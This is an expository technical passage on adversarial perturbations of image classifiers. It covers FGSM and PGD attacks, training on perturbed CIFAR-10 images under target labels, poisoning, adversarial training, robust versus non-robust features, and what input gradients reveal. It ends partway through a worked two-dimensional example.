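# What models learn from adversarial perturbations of their training data

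## Perturbations, labels and the ways of training on them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed from a trained model's gradients, that changes the model's prediction. Most research uses image classifiers. A network that recognises a frog in a photograph may classify it as a horse after every pixel has shifted by a few brightness steps, even though a person comparing the two versions sees the same frog in both.

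Such images can also serve as training data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) picked a random class for each image in a training set, perturbed the image until a trained network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it as that class. To a person, nearly all the new labels look wrong. A new network trained on this set alone still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Either the perturbations held information about what frogs and horses look like in ordinary photographs, or the new network got that information in some other way.

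Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial perturbations for neural networks in a 2014 paper, which Ilyas and colleagues cite alongside a 2013 paper by Battista Biggio and colleagues on evading classifiers at test time. Szegedy's group found its perturbations with a slow numerical optimiser, and noticed that networks with other architectures or training data often misclassified the same perturbed images, an effect now known as transfer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the optimiser with a one-line formula, which made perturbations fast enough to compute during training.

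### Computing a perturbation

A classifier takes an input x and returns a probability for every class. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. For an image, x is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The classifier's behaviour depends on its weights, θ. A loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on x if the right label is y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to y, so it is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one.

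Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and uses it to change the weights so that the loss falls. An attack keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead. This input gradient, ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), contains one number for each brightness value in the image, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation computes both gradients.

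A perturbation also needs a limit on its size, since an unlimited one could turn the frog into a photograph of a horse. This limit is called the budget, ε, and it has meaning only with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The L∞ norm (or max norm) is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

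Most of the experiments on this question use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph belongs to one of ten classes, including frog, horse, cat, ship and truck.

An image of this size consists of 3,072 numbers, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Ilyas and colleagues gave their attack an L2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, that changes each number by about 0.009, a little over two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) uses an L∞ budget of 8/255. A perturbation that changes every number by the full 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the budget of Ilyas and colleagues. Results obtained under different norms are therefore hard to compare directly, even when both perturbations are invisible.

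The formula of Goodfellow and colleagues is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x′ is the perturbed input, y is the correct label, and sign replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0. The method uses signs because an L∞ budget lets each number in the image change independently by up to ε. If the loss is roughly linear over such a short distance, an attacker raises it most by changing every number by the full ε in whichever direction increases the loss. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that implementations then clip the result to valid pixel values. In the best-known demonstration, a perturbation with ε = 0.007 changed a network's classification of one photograph from "panda" to "gibbon".

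This attack is untargeted: it drives the loss on the correct label up and accepts whatever wrong class comes out. A targeted attack names the wrong class in advance. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets the two formulas side by side, and the targeted one differs in two symbols:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, t))

The target label t replaces y, and the minus sign makes the step reduce the loss, moving the input towards those that the model assigns to t. With two classes, the targeted and untargeted versions are equivalent, because leaving one class means entering the other. They differ when there are ten classes, and the experiment with wrong labels needs the targeted version.

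One step is crude when the loss curves. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps and measures the gradient afresh after each:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)) )

The subscript k counts the steps, α is the length of one step, and Π is the projection, which returns an image that has left the budget around the original x to the nearest point inside it. A targeted version replaces y with t and the plus sign with a minus sign, as before. Under an L2 budget, the attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, so every step covers the same distance. Ilyas and colleagues made their relabelled CIFAR-10 images this way, with 100 steps of length 0.1.

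PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much it misses by starting it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. They found that the final losses were close together and conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. This evidence is empirical, so robust accuracy (accuracy on perturbed test inputs) needs to be reported with the attack and the budget.

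### Three ways of training on perturbed images

To train a model on perturbed images, researchers must choose a label for each image and decide whether its perturbation stays fixed during training. They have tried three combinations of these choices, which have similar names but are used to answer different questions.

| Set-up | Whose gradients give the perturbation, and when | Label attached | Question |
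|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation learning | A separately trained source model's, once, before training | The target label, towards which the attack pushed the image | Do perturbations carry information about a class that holds for clean data? |
| Fixed perturbations with correct labels | A separately trained source model's, once, before training | The original, correct label | Can perturbations in the training data stop a model from learning what works on clean data? |
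| Adversarial training | Those of the model in training, again at every step | The original, correct label | Can a model learn to answer correctly for every input within the budget? |

"Clean data" here means unperturbed, correctly labelled examples from the original distribution.

In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) call the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues "perturbation learning". The procedure starts with an ordinary classifier, the source model, trained on clean data. For each training image, the experimenter picks a target label t, runs a targeted attack on the source model, and stores the perturbed image with t in place of the correct label. The experimenter then trains a new model, starting from random weights, on only these stored pairs and tests it on clean images.

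Ilyas and colleagues picked t by two rules. Under the first, t is drawn at random from all the classes, so about a tenth of CIFAR-10 images keep their correct label by chance. Under the second, t is the class after the correct one (class 1 becomes class 2, class 2 becomes class 3, and the last becomes the first), so every label is wrong in a consistent way. The second rule is the harder test, because a model that learned to recognise the visible objects would do well on the training set but get the clean test images systematically wrong.

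*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) distinguishes this kind of learning from training with noisy labels, where perhaps 20% of the labels are wrong and the rest are correct. The paper also distinguishes it from adversarial training, which uses the same attack but otherwise has little in common with it.

Fixed perturbed images that keep their correct labels are called a poison, meaning training data altered so that models trained on it work badly. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports that a network trained on such images has low accuracy on clean ones, including the unperturbed originals of its own training images. This is nearly the opposite of perturbation learning, in which a network trained on perturbed images with wrong labels still learns to classify clean images. The 2022 paper on learning speed made its poisons using a ResNet-18,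 a common image network, trained beforehand on clean CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs (passes through the data).

Adversarial training keeps the correct labels too, but lets no perturbation stand for long. Mądry and colleagues write its aim as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over clean examples (x, y), δ is a perturbation, and S is the set of perturbations that the budget allows. The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Each training step changes the weights, so the attack has to run again before the next one. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained this way with FGSM, weighting the clean and perturbed versions of each image equally and updating the perturbations for the current model throughout training.

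A single image is enough to show how much hangs on the label. Take a photograph x of a frog and a perturbation δ that pushes it towards "horse", and feed x + δ to the simplest classifier, which keeps one list of weights w for each class and scores an image by multiplying weights and pixels and adding up. One training step with the cross-entropy loss changes the weights of class c by

Δw = η · (1[c = label] − p) · (x + δ)

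where η is the step size, p is the probability that the model currently gives to class c, and the bracket 1[c = label] equals 1 for the labelled class and 0 for all others. If the label reads "horse", the factor is positive for the horse weights, and the pattern δ enters them with a plus sign: it becomes evidence for "horse". If the label reads "frog", the factor for the horse weights is negative and the one for the frog weights positive. The same pattern, in the same pixels, now counts against "horse" and in favour of "frog".

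The picture of the frog affects the weights along with δ, and it is far larger than δ. Across a whole training set, however, the two can differ in how consistently they match the labels. Kumano and colleagues illustrate this with a toy set of six perturbed images in which each visible animal appears twice, under two different wrong labels: the frogs are labeled "horse" and "cat", the horses "cat" and "frog", and the cats "frog" and "horse". The visible animal therefore never determines the label. The experiment tests the hypothesis that perturbations contain something characteristic of their target class. If they do, the perturbation matches the label in every image.

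With correct labels and a fixed perturbation that always pushes frogs towards "horse", both the visible frog and the hidden pattern predict "frog" on the training set, and a model may use either. A model that relies on the pattern will classify ordinary photographs of horses as frogs if they contain it too. Adversarial training prevents a model from relying on δ. Once the model uses the pattern to predict "frog", the next attack on a frog picture removes or reverses the pattern, and the loss goes up again.

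### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define what it means for a pattern to "match" a class. They work with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a single number, so it need not be a region of the image or anything a person could name. They scale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data, so that a feature doesn't seem more useful just because its numbers are larger.

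A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the correct label on clean data:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set Δ(x), chosen separately for each input:

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

The infimum, inf, is the lowest value that y · f can reach or approach within the budget. A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first inequality for some ρ clearly above zero and fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. Its correlation with the label is real, and an attacker can reverse it. (A feature whose worst-case correlation is exactly zero slips between the two definitions.)

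For example, suppose that a feature equals +1 on every cat and −1 on every dog, and that no perturbation within the budget can move it by more than 0.1. Its usefulness is 1 and its worst-case correlation is 0.9, so it is robust. Now suppose that a faint quantity in the image equals +0.05 on every cat and −0.05 on every dog, and that the budget again allows a shift of 0.1. Scaling to variance 1 multiplies the quantity by 20, which gives a feature that is also +1 on cats and −1 on dogs, with a usefulness of 1. But scaling also increases the permitted shift to 2, which is enough to move every cat to −1 and every dog to +1, so the worst-case correlation is −1 and the feature is not robust.

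On clean data the two features predict the label equally well. Ordinary training selects features for their correlation with the label and ignores what an attacker could do to them, so it doesn't favor either one. Which features count as robust depends on the perturbation budget, which people choose. With a permitted shift of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the faint feature would keep a worst-case correlation of 0.8 and count as robust.

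In these terms, a perturbation contains a feature of "horse" if adding it to an image moves some useful feature towards the value it has on horses. The definitions are broader than the intuition behind them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) concede in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the definitions also include mixtures of a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one.

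## What an input gradient says about the learned function

Every attack described above computes its perturbation from the input gradient, so a perturbation can contain information about frogs and horses only if the gradient does. A linear classifier is the simplest example of how a gradient could contain such information.

### Traces of the training data

With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a linear classifier computes a score f(x) = w · x, one weight per input number, and answers with the sign of the score. The derivative of the score with respect to x is w, whatever x is. One input gradient therefore reveals the whole classifier. For two classes the cross-entropy loss is L = log(1 + exp(−y w · x)), and its input gradient is

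∇ₓL = −y · s · w, where s = 1 / (1 + exp(y w · x))

Here s is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label. The loss gradient always lies along w, but it shrinks as the model becomes more confident.

As in the frog example, a training step adds each input to the weights with a sign that depends on its label, here as a multiple of s · y · x. If the weights start at zero, they end as

w = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0

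The input gradient of this classifier is a weighted sum of its training examples, with one class counted negatively. The coefficient αᵢ of example i grows most at the steps where the model misclassifies that example or classifies it with low confidence. An L2 attack that adds a multiple of the gradient to a photograph therefore adds a faint blend of the training photographs.

Some of this carries over to networks. If the first layer multiplies the input by a matrix W, each training step adds a weighted sum of training inputs to every row of W, and the input gradient is a weighted sum of those rows. The gradient is therefore a combination of training inputs plus a remainder from the random starting weights. In a convolutional layer, the training steps add patches of images to the filters instead of whole images. The coefficients now depend on the later layers and on the input, and the algebra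 doesn't guarantee that they identify a class. The theorems on two-layer networks, covered later, show that they do under further assumptions.

A network's gradient also describes less of the function. It gives the best linear approximation near one input:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇ₓf(x) · δ

A ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged, so a network built from ReLU units is piecewise linear. The gradient's linear approximation at x is exact within the piece that contains x but can fail completely outside it.

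Averaging over many inputs recovers more. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) describes one such summary, the average gradient outer product:

G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The diagonal entries of the average gradient outer product measure how sensitive the output is, on average, to each input number. According to the Neural Feature Ansatz, which the paper restates from earlier work, WᵀW for any layer of a fully trained network is highly correlated with this matrix, computed with respect to that layer's inputs. For a linear classifier the two are identical, since both equal wwᵀ. For deep networks, the ansatz is supported by experiments and partial theory. It describes an average over inputs, so the gradient at a single photograph may look quite different.

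### How far a small perturbation moves the loss

Write g for the loss gradient at x. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the loss by g · δ, the sum of the products gⱼδⱼ. Under an L∞ budget ε the best δ is the fast gradient sign step, which raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of g's entries, its L1 norm. Under an L2 budget the best δ points along g and raises the loss by ε times the Euclidean length of g. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, write both cases as

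max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of g · δ = ε · ‖g‖\*

where ‖g‖\*, the dual norm, is the largest value that g · δ can take when δ has size 1.

The number of input dimensions, d, matters because the attacker makes every term of the sum positive. If all d entries of g have magnitude c, the L∞ attack raises the loss by εcd. With random noise of the same size, the terms mostly cancel, and the loss typically changes by εc√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, where d = 3,072, the attack changes the loss about 55 times as much as the noise does.

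Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from a linear model that vulnerability grows in proportion to d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this, because c also depends on d. Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance of about 1/d to keep a sum over d inputs at a stable size, so c shrinks like 1/√d and the product cd grows like √d. They prove this growth for a wide class of ReLU networks at initialisation, almost regardless of architecture, though the theorems don't cover residual connections (shortcuts that let a signal skip layers).

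To test whether it persists after training, the same group enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to as many as 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained similar networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the L1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d, while accuracy stayed the same. Copying pixels adds no information, and a network that averaged the copies would be no more vulnerable to an L∞ attack than before. In this experiment, at least, the extra vulnerability therefore comes from the networks, not the images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), which covers many image datasets and architectures, agrees that high dimension is fundamental, but leaves open whether the cause is network architecture or how the data are arranged in a high-dimensional space.

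Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average gradient norm almost determined how often attacks succeeded across CIFAR-10 networks trained in several ways. But the norm has to be measured on images outside the training set. As training continued, gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images, so gradients measured on the training set understate how steep the function is elsewhere.

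### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that inputs have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and that the labels +1 and −1 are equally common. Each class is Gaussian, with means μ = (1, 0.2) and −μ respectively, and both have the covariance matrix Σ = diag(1, 0.01). Within a class, the coordinates are therefore independent, with standard deviations of 1 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂.

The log-odds of class +1 are 2μᵀΣ⁻¹x. Dividing each entry of μ by the variance of that feature gives Σ⁻¹μ = (1/1, 0.2/0.01) = (1, 20), so the best possible classifier predicts the sign of x₁ + 20x₂. For inputs of class +1, this score has mean 1 + 20 × 0.2 = 5 and variance 1 + 400 × 0.01 = 5, which puts the mean √5 ≈ 2.24 standard deviations above zero. Since the score is Gaussian, the classifier is correct on 98.7% of these inputs.

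| Classifier | Standard deviations from class mean to boundary | Clean accuracy | L2 distance from class mean to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₁ | 1 | 84.1% | 1 |
| Sign of x₂ | 2 | 97.7% | 0.2 |
| Sign of x₁ + 20x₂ | 2.24 | 98.7% | 0.25 |

The last column follows from the first-order rule, which is exact for a linear score. The score at the class mean is 5, and its gradient (1, 20) has length √401 ≈ 20.02, so a perturbation of length 5/20.02 ≈ 0.25 brings the score to zero. It moves the point (1, 0.2) to about (0.988, −0.049). The first coordinate has hardly changed and still looks typical of class +1, but any further movement in the same direction changes the predicted class.

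Someone who looked only at the gradient would conclude that the classes differ along x₂, since the gradient lies within 3° of that axis. But the line between the class means is 76° from the gradient and much closer to the x₁ axis. When training starts with all weights at zero, the first step counts every example equally and makes the weights proportional to (1, 0.2), the direction of the line between the means. Most of the examples that this early classifier gets wrong have an x₁ of the wrong sign and a typical x₂. Adding these examples to the weights, each multiplied by its label, lowers the weight on x₁ and raises the weight on x₂. With enough steps, the direction turns to (1, 20).

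The size of a loss gradient can be badly misleading even here. The classifier has weights (2, 40), which match the true odds, when it is trained to its optimum with the cross-entropy loss. At the class mean, its probability for the wrong label is about 0.000045. The first-order formula predicts that an L2 perturbation of 0.25 will raise the loss by less than 0.0005, but the actual rise is 0.69, about 1,500 times as much. The gradient points in the right direction and is tiny only because the loss is nearly flat wherever the model is confident.

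*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) gives a formula that connects this example with the definitions of useful and robust features. For a linear feature with weights a, scaled to variance 1, the worst-case correlation with the label is the ordinary correlation minus ε‖a‖\*/‖a‖_Σ, where ‖a‖_Σ is the root mean square of a · x over both classes together. With an L2 budget of 0.25, x₁ has an ordinary correlation of 0.71 and a worst-case correlation of 0.53, while x₂ has 0.89 and −0.22. So x₂ is the more useful feature, but only x₁ is robust.

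Goh split the frog and truck photographs in CIFAR-10 into their principal directions and found none that was both clearly useful and clearly non-robust. The directions with fine detail were less robust and also less useful. He obtained useful, non-robust features only by combining directions, for example by adding up many weak ones. In photographs, a combination of many faint patterns may play the role that x₂ plays here.

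### Two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues analyse the general form of this problem, in which two Gaussian classes have means ±μ and a shared covariance Σ. They trace vulnerability to a mismatch between the L2 norm, which limits the attacker, and the Mahalanobis distance, which is determined by the data. The L2 norm counts a step of 0.1 the same in every direction. The Mahalanobis distance measures steps in standard deviations, so the same step counts as a tenth of a standard deviation along x₁ and a full one along x₂. The best classifier uses the Mahalanobis distance, and an attacker gains most by moving in directions where a small L2 step covers a large Mahalanobis distance.

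Their Theorem 1 puts a number on the mismatch. The attacker tries to raise the negative log-likelihood of x under its correct class, a loss that is high when x would be an unusual member of that class, and pays a price for the size of the perturbation, set by a constant C. Up to a constant factor, the average rise in the loss is

tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d = Σⱼ [(1 + 1/(Cσⱼ − 1))² − 1]

where tr is the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), I is the identity matrix, d is the number of dimensions and σⱼ are the variances of the data along their principal axes. The theorem states the price as C‖δ‖₂, but the formula corresponds to a price on the squared length. For a fixed total variance the rise is smallest when all the σⱼ are equal, that is, when the data cloud is round and the two measures of distance agree up to scale.

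In the running example, the attacker's problem has a finite answer only if C exceeds 1/0.01 = 100. With C = 200, x₁ contributes 0.01 to the sum and x₂ contributes 3. If the cloud were round with the same total variance (0.505 along each axis), the sum would be 0.04.

The formula doesn't contain μ, so it can't be used to calculate the error rate. The attacker it models makes an input look unlike its own class, usually by exaggerating whatever is already unusual about it, and doesn't necessarily push it towards the other class. The distance of 0.25 to the boundary has to come from a separate calculation, which supports the same conclusion. With the same means and the round cloud, the best classifier would put each class mean 1.02 from the boundary, four times as far. Its clean accuracy would be lower, at 92.4%, because the precise coordinate would be noisy.

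### Inputs that matter to the model but not to the label

The gradient (1, 20) correctly describes how the score responds to changes in the input, but it does not by itself show what distinguishes the classes. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) separates these two meanings of *importance*, influence on a model's decision and statistical relation to the label, and shows why the first does not imply the second. Suppose that x₁ = y + n, where y is the label and n is noise, and that x₂ = n. The rule x₁ − x₂ recovers the label perfectly. It gives x₂ as much weight as x₁, although x₂ by itself is unrelated to the label. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

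*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that several popular methods for scoring input importance reduce to the weight vector when the model is linear, so they all assign importance to suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a correction by Haufe and colleagues that multiplies the weights by the covariance of the inputs. The corrected weights describe how each input varies with the score, rather than how the score responds to a change in that input. In the running example, the correction turns (1, 20) into (1, 0.2), which is the direction of the class means. An attack follows the uncorrected weights, so in photographs it may alter pixels that only help the model cancel noise.

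Nonlinear models have the same problem at each input. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) constructs a task whose best classifier is the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), where x₃ only removes a disturbance from x₁ and x₂. At an input where the two factors equal 2 and 1, the gradient of the product is (1, 2, 1), which gives x₃ as much weight as x₁. The paper's method applies the covariance correction in a neighbourhood of the input and reduces the weight of x₃ to zero.

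### Changing the gradients without changing the answers

A gradient need not describe the model, although these examples rely on the assumption that it does. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show this for a common kind of gradient, that of a logit, the raw score a classifier computes for each class. The classifier turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between them. Adding the same function of the input to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change each logit's gradient arbitrarily.

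Suppose the classifier in the running example has logits x₁ + 20x₂ for class +1 and −x₁ − 20x₂ for class −1. Adding 1000x₁ to both logits doesn't change the classifier's answers, but it changes the gradient of the +1 logit from (1, 20), which points mostly along x₂, to (1001, 20), which points mostly along x₁.

The gradient of the loss does not change, because the added function cancels, so this trick does not affect attacks that follow the loss. Those attacks are vulnerable to another trick, in which Srinivas and Fleuret add a very small, very rapid sine wave to the loss itself. A wave of height 0.001 alters the loss by at most 0.001 at any input, but its slope can be 1,000 if it oscillates fast enough. The gradient at a point is then almost useless for predicting how the loss behaves over a whole perturbation budget. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such waves,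 though some defences have hidden a model's useful gradients in other ways. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that attackers broke those defences by reconstructing approximate gradients.

Gradients can be this arbitrary, yet those of ordinary networks often show recognisable outlines. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit behaves like the logarithm of a probability density over the images of its class, which would make its gradient point towards more typical images of that class. The gradients should then be easier to interpret when this implied density is closer to the true one.

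They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, by adding a term to the training of a ResNet-18 that pulled the implied density towards the data or pushed it away. Then they started from random inputs, followed the gradient to raise a class's logit, and checked whether a separately trained network classified the resulting image as that class. It did so for 59.5% of the images from the ordinary model, 72.8% from the model whose density was pulled towards the data, and 16.4% from the model whose density was pushed away. The last two models had similar accuracy on real test images, 72.2% and 74.9%. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ widely in how much information their gradients contain about the classes.

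A penalty on the size of the gradients did better still, at 80.1%, although it doesn't involve a density, and Srinivas and Fleuret don't explain why. In another test, they used gradients to choose the least relevant pixels of an image and replaced those pixels with the image's average value. The gradients of the model with the better density were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels that the ordinary network could do without. This makes it harder to read a gradient as an account of one particular model. It is more encouraging for perturbation learning, because it suggests that gradients can hold information about the data that isn't specific to the model they came from.

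### Whether large gradients mark the pixels that matter

People who use gradients to explain a classification usually assume that the pixels with the largest gradients matter most. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this by ranking the pixels of every image by gradient size. They made one dataset with only the top-ranked pixels and another with only the bottom-ranked ones, set all other pixels to zero, and trained new networks on each. If the assumption holds, the networks trained on the top-ranked pixels should be more accurate.

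The assumption held for small fully connected networks on photographs of house numbers. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, gradient rankings were mostly no better than random ones. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the rankings were worse than random. When the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels, keeping those with the smallest gradients gave higher accuracy than keeping those with the largest. For adversarially trained networks, the assumption held on all four datasets.

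Removing pixels is a contested way to test explanations. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that filling the gaps with a fixed value can distort the results, and Shah and colleagues filled them with zeros. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that two refinements of the plain gradient also often score poorly on such tests, and it calls evaluation by removal itself a serious challenge. The negative results on CIFAR-10 are therefore inconclusive evidence against the assumption.

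Shah and colleagues' other experiment avoids the difficulty because they built the dataset and knew where the information was. Each image in BlockMNIST stacks two blocks in random order, a handwritten 0 or 1 that determines the class and a square pattern that is the same for both classes. Trained networks reached 99.99% test accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their answers. Yet their gradients were large on both blocks. In networks trained on a version with the digit always on top, the gradients were large only on the digit.

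The researchers call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient at one image also marks places where the informative part sits in other images. They prove a version of it for very wide networks with one hidden layer, using simplified inputs made of d blocks. The signal sits in one of the first d/2 blocks, chosen at random. For one of the classifiers that separate the classes by the widest possible margin, the gradient has the same size on every block that could hold the signal and is zero on the rest.

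Leakage makes the gradient a poor explanation of a single prediction, but the gradient still describes the function accurately. A network that looks for digits in both places would respond if a faint digit appeared on the square pattern. An attack exploits this response, so its perturbation can contain a pattern typical of a class where the original image shows nothing like it.

Later work suggests that the leakage is not needed for accuracy. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) again found substantial leakage in an accurate BlockMNIST model, then edited the model using a single cleaned example. The edit markedly reduced leakage, and accuracy stayed comparable or rose. Other groups look for training methods or formulas that give cleaner maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes plain gradient maps as noisy and notes that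 gradient-based explanations can be manipulated without changing the predicted label.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) expresses a trained network, without changing it, as the difference between two functions that never decrease as their inputs grow. The gradients of these two functions change less under small perturbations than the original network's gradient, and they are concentrated much more clearly on the relevant parts of the image. But adding the same increasing function to both would change their gradients without changing their difference, which is the network's output. The cleaner gradient maps therefore depend on the chosen split as well as on the learned function, the same difficulty Srinivas and Fleuret found with logits.

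## Training on perturbed inputs under the label they were pushed towards

A gradient map shows where a model is sensitive, but not whether the model is responding to features shared by other photographs of the same class. A more direct test is to train a new model on the perturbations and measure how well it classifies unperturbed photographs.

### Building the training sets

For the perturbation learning experiment described earlier, Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, as the source model. They made one training set with random targets and another with targets determined by the original class. They then trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on clean photographs.

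They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect. They used an L2 budget of 3 instead of 0.5.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, targets fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

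The baseline for guessing is less obvious on Restricted ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes it draws on are breeds of dog. Unless the test set is rebalanced, a classifier that always answers "dog" would be right 58% of the time. But a network could hardly learn to do this from these training sets. Random targets are spread evenly over the nine classes, and the fixed rule labels every dog "cat", so most of the labels in the fixed-rule set are "cat".

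Researchers normally set aside part of the training data and stop training when accuracy on that part peaks, but here that part would be mislabeled in the same way as the rest. Ilyas and colleagues therefore reported accuracy at the last step of training, not at the best one. They also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of test photographs, in case years of reusing the standard test set had inflated the results. The network trained with random targets scored 55% and the one trained with fixed targets scored 44%, both higher than the usual relation between accuracy on the two test sets would predict.

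These accuracies indicate that standard attacks change, at least in part, patterns that help a model classify clean photographs. If an attack exploited only a quantity unrelated to the classes, which the source model weighted heavily because of overfitting, a new network trained on the perturbed images would learn to rely on that quantity too and would do no better than guessing on clean photographs. Engstrom and colleagues describe this as the difference between a model that is merely sensitive to a pattern and one that relies on a pattern because it helps. The result doesn't extend to every perturbation. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed some that fool one network, do not transfer to others, and teach a new network nothing useful.

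### Why fixed targets are the harder test

With random targets, a network can ignore the visible object without losing training accuracy. With fixed targets, where each label is the class after the correct one, the visible object predicts the training label perfectly, so it competes with the perturbation. The new network can learn to label frogs "horse", or it can learn to recognise whatever the attack added to make the source model predict "horse". Only the second rule leads to correct answers on clean photographs.

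To see how much the visible objects had influenced the network, Ilyas and colleagues tested it again with the test labels shifted by one class, as the training labels had been. The network assigned 43.7% of the clean photographs to the correct class and 16.2% to the next class, compared with an average of 5% to each of the other eight. So it had learned to some extent to match visible objects with the next class, but it had learned more from the perturbations.

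The fixed-target result is also relevant to a weakness in the definitions, which count a mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one as a useful, non-robust feature. Engstrom and colleagues point out that an attack on such a mixture would reverse only the useless part. The robust part would still indicate the original class, so the new network would connect it with the wrong label and classify clean photographs poorly. Accuracy on clean photographs was well above chance, so such mixtures can't be the whole explanation.

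In a control experiment, Ilyas and colleagues generated the perturbations with an adversarially trained source model. This model still classified 70.9% of test photographs correctly under attacks with a budget of 0.5, so most attacks on it should fail to produce the target class. A new network trained on the perturbed images scored 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with fixed ones. When the test labels were shifted to the next class, the network with fixed targets scored 65.5%. It had learned to recognise the visible objects and name the next class, as one would expect when the perturbations contain little useful information.

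### The two-dimensional example with target labels

The running example shows where the line between these outcomes lies. Its two classes have means μ = (1, 0.2) and −μ, with standard deviations of 1 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂. Let the source model be the best classifier, with weights w = (1, 20), and let u = w/‖w‖ ≈ (0.05, 0.999) be the direction of its gradient. The attack moves each input a distance ε towards its target t, which is +1 or −1:

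x′ = x + ε t u

The new model is linear, with weights v. Least squares chooses v to make the average of (v · x′ − t)² as small as possible, which requires

E[x′x′ᵀ] v = E[t x′]

Suppose first that the targets are random. Then t is independent of x, so the right-hand side is just εu. On the left, E[x′x′ᵀ] equals M + ε²uuᵀ, where M = Σ + μμᵀ has the entries 2 and 0.05 on its diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere. Moving the term with uuᵀ to the right gives

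M v = (ε − ε² u · v) u

The bracket is a single number, so for any budget v points along M⁻¹u, which is about (−1, 10.1). On clean inputs of class +1, the score −x₁ + 10.1x₂ has a mean of 1.02 and a standard deviation of 1.42, so the new model is right 76% of the time. A smaller budget only means that the model needs more examples to find this direction.

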